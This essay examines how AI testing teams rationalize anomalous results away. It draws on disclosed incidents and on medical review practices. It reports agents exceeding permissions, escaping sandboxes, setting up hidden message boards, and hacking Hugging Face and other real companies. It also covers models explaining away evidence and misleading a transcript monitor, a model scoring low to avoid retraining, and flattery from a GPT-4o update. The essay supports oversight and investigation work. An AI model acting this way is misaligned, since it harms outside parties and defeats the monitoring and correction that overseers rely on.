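# Preventing anomalous AI evaluation results from being rationalized away

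## What an anomaly is and how it comes to be dismissed

In AI testing, an anomaly is a result or behaviour that departs from what the testing team expected or from the baseline, the counts and rates the team has recorded in the past. Companies that build AI models find anomalies both when they test models before release and when they monitor them in use. Many have mundane causes, such as a broken test or a badly worded instruction. A few are early signs that a model will act against the wishes of the people who run it. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several such signs in 2026 before its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

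The team that finds an anomaly has to interpret it, often in a hurry and with a stake in the conclusion. A convenient explanation is one, true or false, that the team accepts because it requires no burdensome action, before testing it against alternatives.

### How a team tests and monitors a model

In an invented example, a company is nine days from releasing an agent, which is a model that uses tools and chooses its own next steps in a loop. The team gives it the same software-repair job 200 times and tells it in the instructions that the machine has no internet access. In one attempt, the agent finds that a program library is missing, sends a request to an outside address and appears to receive the library in reply. It then finishes the job and passes.

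Each attempt is called a run, and its transcript is the full record of what the model wrote, did and received. The harness is the software and environment in which the model works during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the infrastructure that hosts the agent's workspace, tracks calls to the model and handles grading. In the example, the harness should have blocked network access. The request to the outside address appears in the transcript but not in the grade, so anyone who looks only at the grade will see a success.

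The team has 200 transcripts to get through, so it relies on a monitor, a program that reads transcripts or actions and flags some for attention. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs scanners. Some search for fixed words and others put a question to a language model, and they can work while the agent is running or afterwards. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword, they caught a few but missed others that were worded differently, so a lack of flags is weak evidence that nothing happened.

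The transcript may also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Suppose it reads: "Library missing. Network may be blocked. Try the mirror." Written reasoning may not reflect what drives the action, so these lines may not fully explain what the model did, even though they appear to.

A further complication is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

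A model's remarks about being tested are a poor gauge of whether it recognises a test or behaves differently because of it. Li and colleagues treat such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a model's statement that it is in a test has little effect on its behaviour. Awareness can also leave a team with no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model voiced its awareness so often.

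### The usual explanations and what each predicts

Six explanations come readily to hand for the agent's request. Each one has consequences that the team could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts in the example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness fault | Network records show an open route, or a reply from a copy stored inside the harness | The route was closed and the agent found a way round |
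| Ambiguous prompt | A plain sentence forbidding outside connections ends the requests | Requests continue under the plain sentence |
| Role-play | Requests depend on a story or persona in the prompt | Requests also occur in an ordinary work setting |
| Awareness of the test | The rate changes when the team removes signs of a test | The rate stays the same in a realistic setting |
| Chance | The count fits the baseline, and fresh runs do not raise it | Fresh runs give a count the baseline would rarely produce |
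| One-off in an old model | The current model does not do it, over enough runs | The current model does it too |

Several of these explanations are benign, meaning the behaviour does not show a dangerous disposition. The competing explanation is misalignment, in which the model knew it was acting against what its users or developers wanted. If it did not know, the act was a mistake, as when an agent took the outside address for a local server. An agent that understood the network was off limits and looked for a way around the restriction was misaligned, and we would expect it to keep making the requests even with a clearer prompt and a plainer setting.

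Harness faults are common enough that blaming them is a reasonable habit. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles an airline's customers. Nine tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that models solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

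But a harness fault may explain only part of an event. An open route explains how the request got out, but not why the agent sent it after reading that it had no internet access. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports a similar real case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a misconfiguration had left the internet open and one model carried on after recognising that it had probably reached real systems.

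The role-play explanation has serious defenders. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) with the search for language in apes, argues that a model has no single character. Like an actor, it can play a gangster or a charlatan on request, and observers who describe the performance in terms of beliefs and desires may see intentions that aren't there. This is a good reason to be cautious about attributing motives, but it is less reassuring about consequences, because a request that an agent sends while playing a role still reaches its destination.

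Chance is the explanation that teams can check with arithmetic. If the baseline is one outside request per 1,000 runs, a batch of 200 runs will contain at least one about 18% of the time, so a single request is unremarkable. Three or more would occur in only about one in a thousand such batches. A count that fits the baseline shows only that the rate has not risen, and the baseline may consist of events that nobody investigated.

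Testing the "old model" explanation takes more runs than teams usually do. If the new model still makes such a request once in 200 runs, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 200 runs will show none. The team would need about 600 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Correct dismissals and untested ones

Dismissing an anomaly can be right, and the best evidence for this comes from researchers who tried to prove that a dismissal was correct. Gerson and Aditya study how to tell a model's benign motives from malign ones. They gave the model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a file stating that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. R1 could score close to 100%, yet it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. Its chain of thought suggested that it was trying to follow instructions, although the low scores look like self-preservation. R1 kept quoting a sentence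 about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that it had been instructed to do badly.

Gerson and Aditya then rewrote the material to make the request clearer while leaving the consequences in the file. The share of low scores from R1 fell to 6.5% under one version and 4.2% under another, close to R1's ordinary error rate. In OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero. The rewriting also lengthened the file and marked the consequences as not meant for models, so some of the drop may have come from R1 attending less to the consequences. Still, the result supports the confusion explanation, which would have been undermined if low scores had stayed as common.

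A colleague who attributed the low scores to confusion before that experiment would have been just as correct, but would have had no grounds for saying so. Because the two dismissals use the same words, a reader can distinguish them only by the record of what the team checked.

Some systems dismiss ambiguous anomalies by default. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers public reports of AI misbehaviour, instructs its classifier to assume mundane error when uncertain. That rule is sensible for a conservative count but much less suitable for deciding whether to close a case. It also becomes harder to justify over time because, as the paper notes, incapacity is a less plausible explanation for certain behaviours as models grow more capable.

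A harmless motive does not make the test result valid either. NIST, the US standards agency, holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The agent that downloaded its missing library did not complete the task under the conditions the team meant to test, so its pass should not count even if the download was an innocent mistake.

### Missed signals, false alarms and who pays

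A team misses a signal when it dismisses an anomaly caused by a real hazard, and raises a false alarm when it treats a harmless anomaly as dangerous. With the same information, making one of these errors less often generally means making the other more often.

A false alarm takes up days of the team's time, may make them miss a release date, and may lead engineers to retrain a sound model. It also harms people outside the team, because each unfounded warning makes the next one easier to ignore. But most of the harm is immediate and falls on whoever raised the alarm.

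The harm from a missed signal comes later, to users and sometimes to outsiders. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face reported the 2026 attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The developer can be harmed too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company locked away the main model involved and delayed its most advanced training runs.

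Kirgis and colleagues advise that safety analyses should prioritize missing as few events as possible. They reason that these events are rare, so people can check every flag by hand and discard the false ones. This advice holds as long as there are few enough flags to check.

The workload makes it hard to read every transcript. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If all were that long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need over two working years to finish. By reading a sample, the institute found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, a serious fault that the pass rate alone did not reveal. Dubois and colleagues remark that people are often tempted to rush or skip this reading. Kirgis and colleagues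 attribute this to incentives, because reading takes time and money and there is too little accountability for skipping it.

Release dates also push teams to dismiss anomalies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The team in the example has nine days before release, and it can either write "harness fault" in the log this afternoon or ask for a postponement because of one run in 200.

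Reputation also encourages people to blame the harness, because a misaligned model would embarrass the company far more than a harness fault would embarrass the people who built it. People can respond to all these incentives without acting in bad faith. Gerson and Aditya expect people to under-react by default as long as a model's motive stays ambiguous, and the incentives support their prediction.

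### Three practices from medicine

Hospitals and public health agencies have long faced a similar problem. Most of the odd cases they see turn out to be unimportant, and their busy staff would prefer that all of them were. Three of their practices make the decision whether to dismiss a case depend less on judgement in the moment.

An aberration threshold is a level, fixed in advance, above which an agency treats a count as abnormal. It depends on a case definition, the written criteria for which events to count. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used one such method in its weekly report since 1989, comparing current case numbers with those of the preceding five years (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005, *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*). Slow reporting was one motive for automating detection. Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003),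 in *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, reviewed 1,099 outbreak investigations and found six outbreaks in which deliberate contamination was possible, with reporting delays of up to 26 days. After someone sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001, health departments wanted methods that could start without years of records, and the newer ones need as little as a week of data. Being able to start with so little data matters for AI because a model may be obsolete before anyone has a year of counts.

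An investigation trigger is an event or threshold after which a team must open an investigation, whatever it thinks the cause is. The model comes from patient safety, where the Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organisations, adopted a policy on "sentinel events" in 1996. The current *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines these as events that cause a patient death, severe harm or permanent harm for reasons other than the natural course of the illness. It also lists events that count however small the damage, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. The organisation must complete a systematic analysis of causes within 45 business days, and if it is unsure whether an event qualifies, it must presume that the event needs analysis. The event itself does not affect accreditation, but wilful failure to respond can. An equivalent rule for the invented agent would open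 an investigation after any apparent connection from a closed harness, even if everyone believed that the reply came from a stored copy.

In an independent case review, people who neither ran the test nor gain from its outcome examine a single event. The best-known example is Britain's confidential enquiries into maternal deaths, which began in England and Wales in the 1950s. Experts from several disciplines now review every death during pregnancy or in the year after it (Felker and Knight, 2026, *Preventing Maternal Deaths*). The reviewers come from outside the region where the woman died and work from anonymised notes (Cross-Sudworth, Knight and colleagues, 2019, *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths*). Hospitals also review such deaths themselves, but only 17 of the 140 local reviews that Cross-Sudworth and colleagues assessed involved anyone external.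 Cross-Sudworth and colleagues suspect that tight deadlines and closeness to colleagues make local reviewers less objective. The national enquiries repeatedly find "normalization bias", in which staff put a woman's symptoms down to pregnancy or a passing illness without investigating. METR now wants a similar process for AI agents, in which independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents and be able to run the models themselves.

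## Case reports from AI companies: what teams first concluded and what they found later

Medicine's three practices are worth borrowing only if AI teams misread anomalies. Much of the evidence that they do comes from AI companies. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of anomalies that their staff first interpreted one way and later another. In two of the cases, AI agents attacked other companies' systems during tests, and in the third, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

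### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which had no internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted for that purpose, which did have an outside connection. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

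By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team concluded, or whom it told.

Training continued, and the model that later did most of the damage was partly trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. A quick response in May might therefore have changed the model as well as the network.

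On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

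The responders were right that the activity came from a cybersecurity test, and such a test tells agents to attack things. But this did not settle whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or the infrastructure around them. Artifactory was part of the infrastructure, so its involvement in the sweep was a reason to look further. Agents had gained administrator rights over it the day before, but responders did not discover this until July 5.

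They discovered it because the agents' heavy traffic had taken Artifactory down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. Over the next two days they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and launched a rebuilt version. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

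This response was much more vigorous than the one in June, but it treated the event as a security breach to be closed. In a blog post accompanying the technical report, OpenAI concedes that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the message board existed, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in use in May.

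The repairs blocked one route to the internet but did not address the models' tendency to look for others. On July 8, agents reached the internet another way and set up a new message board. From July 11 to 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test questions. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

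At first, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19 and was about other actions, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While following it up on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the discovery might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators, who had also found an OpenAI address. By July 19, 54 days had passed since agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, and 22 since the on-call staff let the test continue.

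### "Could" and "should"

On August 26, OpenAI published two assessments of how it had handled the early signs. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it uses almost the same sentence with "should" in place of "could", and counts weak escalation among the causes of the incident. By writing "should", OpenAI admits that someone ought to have acted on the signals, not only that the information was available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quoted the milder "could" version.

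Neither document explains why the staff judged as they did. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, looked at the models' behaviour. Its headline figures cover July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The judgements of May and June came before that period.

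Several explanations fit the published facts. The on-call staff may have seen many port sweeps from cybersecurity tests and concluded that they meant nothing. They may not have heard about the sighting in May, and so not known that agents had already got out. They may have been unsure whether they were allowed to halt a test, and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can. They may also have known that a delay would be unwelcome.

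Some evidence points to pressure from executives, though it does not concern these particular judgements. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, describes how two employees warned top executives months before the incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the story's opening. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This suggests that executives put the schedule ahead of stronger monitoring. It does not show whether the people who assessed the signs in May and June knew of the exchange or felt the same pressure.

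### Anthropic's first reading and its revision

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It stopped all such tests that day and found three incidents the next day. In each one, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

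Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which appeared on July 30, describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It did so in four separate runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
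- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its argument depended on the models' belief that the real systems were part of the exercise they had been assigned to attack. They believed this because they had been told they were offline. The evidence for this belief was mostly the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but it warned against drawing conclusions from so few incidents.

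The same statement included contrary evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic reported all this and said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wanted, but gave more weight to the models' own account of what they were doing.

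On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain that case. By the end of the month, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment failures, alongside the operational failure. Anthropic still left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

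Anthropic withdrew the July reading in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9. The company writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had limited the first analysis. Researchers had since read the transcripts more closely, questioned the models, examined their internal activity and rerun them from chosen points with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

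Researchers tested for this bias by taking the results Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was dealing with and showing them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the systems as real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address whether the systems were real. Nobody was asking it about this at the time, which may explain why it often didn't address the matter but hardly explains why it so often described what it saw as simulated.

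| Model | Anthropic's reading on July 30 | Anthropic's reading in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It saw that the company was real and continued, assuming that the company was part of the exercise | It was reckless, because it almost never questioned whether it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It believed that the public registry was simulated | It explained away strong evidence that the registry was real, and may not have fully believed its own account |
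| Internal research model | It stopped when it realised that the target was real, an encouraging sign | It may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns from the same point |

Anthropic calls all of this behaviour misalignment, although some of it may have been a mistake in the earlier sense. It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew that it was acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and only weak signs of unspoken doubts in its internal activity. Opus 4.7 generally seems to have believed that it had permission, which would make its attack a reckless mistake.

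After the revision, Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred in a properly sealed environment. But a team that had settled for the harness explanation would have sealed the environment and had less reason to change how it trained the model.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In a test on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results. With the reasoning included, the monitor had treated the activity as permitted because of the claim that everything was simulated. The same claim had shaped Anthropic's July statement. A team that relies on a model's reasoning to find out what went wrong can end up accepting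 the model's rationalization of what it did.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had an AI agent do the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incidents to April.

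The fourth incident did not fit the July explanation well. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness made the command for doing so fail. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. It never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, although it usually treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. The harness fault was worse than in the other cases because it took away the model's way of stopping. Anthropic considers the model's conduct less worrying for that reason, but notes that the model hardly ever considered whether it might be harming outsiders.

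Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

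That is much stronger evidence than the first search provided. Recovering the known incidents shows that the method can find cases of this kind, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so they are a fairly easy test. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled another monitor built on Claude. Passing transcripts to METR helped even before METR published anything, because Anthropic found the missing set while preparing the transcripts.

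### Dismissals during training

While looking for the causes of the incidents, Anthropic also reconsidered a decision it had made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The second version's training left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

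Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. This copy showed much less biased reasoning than the released model. The small drop in scores could plausibly have been due to chance. At the time, Anthropic had little evidence about whether the tasks helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It ran the experiments that changed its mind only after choosing which version to release.

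Other dismissals were more routine. In its August statement, Anthropic reports that human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Such environments can reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic suspects that these rewards contributed to the incidents. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

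### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Mythos 5's alignment scores were slightly down, but the people who tried the model liked it. A year earlier, OpenAI had faced nearly the opposite situation. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

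OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before release, including automated tests, trials with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with expert testers. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to compare with their impressions.

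OpenAI acknowledged that it then had to choose between holding back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks and releasing it. It released the update because users in the trials had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

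OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said that the testers had noticed something its other measures could not detect. By its account, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The user trials also largely measured whether people liked the answers. A flattering model can do well on that, so the good trial results were weak evidence against the testers' worry.

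OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only people's impressions and the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates before release. It did not specify how strong those impressions would have to be to block a release, which would have been the difficult question in April.

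For both GPT-4o and Mythos 5, the people deciding gave more weight to the evidence that favoured release, though two cases are too few to show a habit. That evidence came largely from measurements in one case and from people's impressions in the other. This suggests that a general rule of trusting numbers over impressions, or the reverse, would not have prevented both errors.

### The limits of case reports

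A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible and show where it occurred. It can also reveal failures to share information between people. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and responders identified it in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. An experiment on how individuals interpret evidence would probably miss such a failure.

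Case reports are much less useful for judging whether a decision was reasonable when someone made it, because the reader already knows the outcome. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had traced 100 alerts to cybersecurity tests that spring, and 99 had been harmless. Letting the next test continue would then have been understandable, though perhaps still a bad choice given the possible damage. If 20 of the 100 had been serious, letting it continue would have been careless. These figures are invented. OpenAI has not published the real ones, and its account of June 27 is compatible with either scenario.

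Hindsight also affects how people describe what a company knew. The Next Web writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May that models were reaching the internet, but OpenAI reports only that an internal team had observed it. The difference matters because information known to one team may not have reached the people who need it.

OpenAI's estimate of what its new safeguards would have achieved has a similar weakness. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it also says that by the time it reviewed past runs, it had improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate is evidence of how well it would catch a repeat, but much weaker evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

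The choice of cases is another limitation. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached before its July statement had not noticed anything. Without the search, those incidents might never have come to light. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. This cluster of reports may reflect a sudden increase in searching as much as a rise in incidents.

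Companies also have little reason to write up cases where they were right to dismiss an anomaly, or where they stopped a test for something harmless. We can therefore use these three cases to study how a dismissal goes wrong, but not to determine how often a convenient explanation is correct or whether AI teams dismiss too many anomalies overall.

Companies also decide what to include in the cases they publish. Marcus predicts that anyone who sues OpenAI over harm from its agents will use the story about the employees' warnings as "Exhibit One". If companies expect their accounts to be used against them in court, they have a reason to describe the technical events in detail and leave out what their staff were thinking.

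## Case reports from public health and hospitals: wrong explanations in both directions

In medicine, outside bodies such as regulators, courts and public inquiries have used internal records and sworn testimony to reconstruct several cases of misread anomalies. Investigators in Oregon mistook a deliberate poisoning for an accident, and managers of an English hospital mistook dangerous care for a clerical problem. Dutch courts made the opposite error when they convicted a nurse of murder after a cluster of deaths that may have been a coincidence.

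### The salmonella outbreak in The Dalles, 1984

On September 17, 1984, the health department in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500 people, began receiving reports of illness from customers of two local restaurants. Laboratory tests found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and fever. The department had recorded only eight infections of this type from 1980 to 1983, according to the CDC's *Case Study III*, a training exercise based on the outbreak. Investigators eventually counted 751 cases in the 1984 outbreak.

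The illness came in two waves, a small one that peaked on September 15 and a much larger one that peaked on September 24. It affected ten restaurants, eight of which had salad bars. *The Town That Was Poisoned* (1985), in the Congressional Record, reproduces a January 1985 letter in which a CDC team gave the state its preliminary findings. The team suspected that infected food handlers had contaminated the salads. At eight of the restaurants, all confirmed customer cases came in the second wave, and at seven of these at least one employee had fallen ill by September 20, before that wave began.

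This was a sensible first guess, because kitchen staff handle salad a lot and nobody cooks it afterwards. Deliberate contamination is also very rare, as the review by Ashford and colleagues found.

But some evidence in the same letter fitted the explanation poorly. The team could not work out how the employees had become infected. Of the 16 who fell ill early and gave detailed information, only one had eaten at either of the restaurants involved in the first wave. No supplier or food linked all ten restaurants, and inspectors found no hygiene failure that could plausibly have caused such a large outbreak.

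The hardest evidence to explain came from banquets. Several restaurants served them during the outbreak, with salad bars that the usual staff had prepared from the usual ingredients, yet the team heard of no illness among the guests. If the handlers had contaminated the food in the kitchen, some guests should have fallen ill. The team suggested that guests stayed well because the banquet salad bars had fewer items and stayed open for less time. The state planned to study how food temperature changes on a salad bar, which would have helped to test this. But the lack of illness at banquets was equally compatible with someone adding bacteria to the public salad bars after the food had left the kitchen.

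The letter states that there was no epidemiological evidence of deliberate contamination. It is hard to say what such evidence would have looked like, because contaminated salad makes people ill whether the contamination was deliberate or accidental. During the investigation, some residents voiced suspicions about restaurant employees and about members of a commune of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who were in a land-use dispute with the county. Investigators asked restaurant managers about disgruntled employees and learned nothing relevant. According to the CDC's training exercise, the investigators' final position was that they could neither prove nor rule out intent, which is more open than the letter suggests.

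An outsider drew the right conclusion from the same data. In *The town that was poisoned*, a speech he gave in Congress on February 28, Weaver (1985) argued that the food handlers were victims too, since they ate where they worked and most of them fell ill at about the same time as the customers. He also gave great weight to the banquets. He admitted he had no direct evidence of sabotage and called for a police investigation.

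Weaver had much weaker grounds for suspecting the commune, including its leaders' threats, its well-equipped medical laboratory and the illness of a county official who had drunk water there. An innocent group could also have had a laboratory and a bitter quarrel with its neighbours, so his speech was a good argument for a search but would have been a poor basis for a conviction.

Oxford University Press (2009) recounts that local inquiries into the commune gradually stopped without hard evidence or direction from the health authorities. About a year after the outbreak, police and the FBI were investigating the commune for wiretapping and immigration fraud when informants told them that members had contaminated the salad bars to influence a county election. In October 1985, the director of the state's public health laboratory found a vial of salmonella at the commune, and tests showed that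 it was identical to the outbreak strain. Investigators could make that comparison because they had characterised the bacteria from the original patients. A court later convicted two members. In 1997, Török, the first signatory of the CDC letter, published the full study with colleagues, and they reported no evidence that sick employees had started the outbreak.

### High death rates at Mid Staffordshire, 2007 to 2009

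In April 2007, an annual guide to English hospitals ranked the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital in Stafford, fourth worst in the country for deaths. The guide's publisher, Dr Foster, used a hospital standardised mortality ratio, which compares the deaths that occurred with the number that would be expected for the patients admitted:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

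Analysts calculate the expected number of deaths by giving each patient the average risk of death for someone of the same age, sex, diagnosis and other characteristics, then adding up the risks. A hospital with average results scores 100. Mid Staffordshire scored 127 for 2005/06, the score a hospital would get if 889 patients died when 700 deaths were expected.

The trust's managers blamed clinical coding, in which clerks turn doctors' notes into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. If the clerks leave out a patient's diabetes or heart failure, the calculation treats the patient as healthier than they were and lowers the expected number of deaths. Suppose full coding would have predicted 889 deaths and incomplete coding predicted only 700. The hospital would then score 127 even if its care were average. A misleading main diagnosis can also lower the expected number. Few people die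 of fainting, so if clerks record fainting as a dying patient's main diagnosis, the death looks almost entirely unexpected. Mid Staffordshire's ratio for fainting was about 300.

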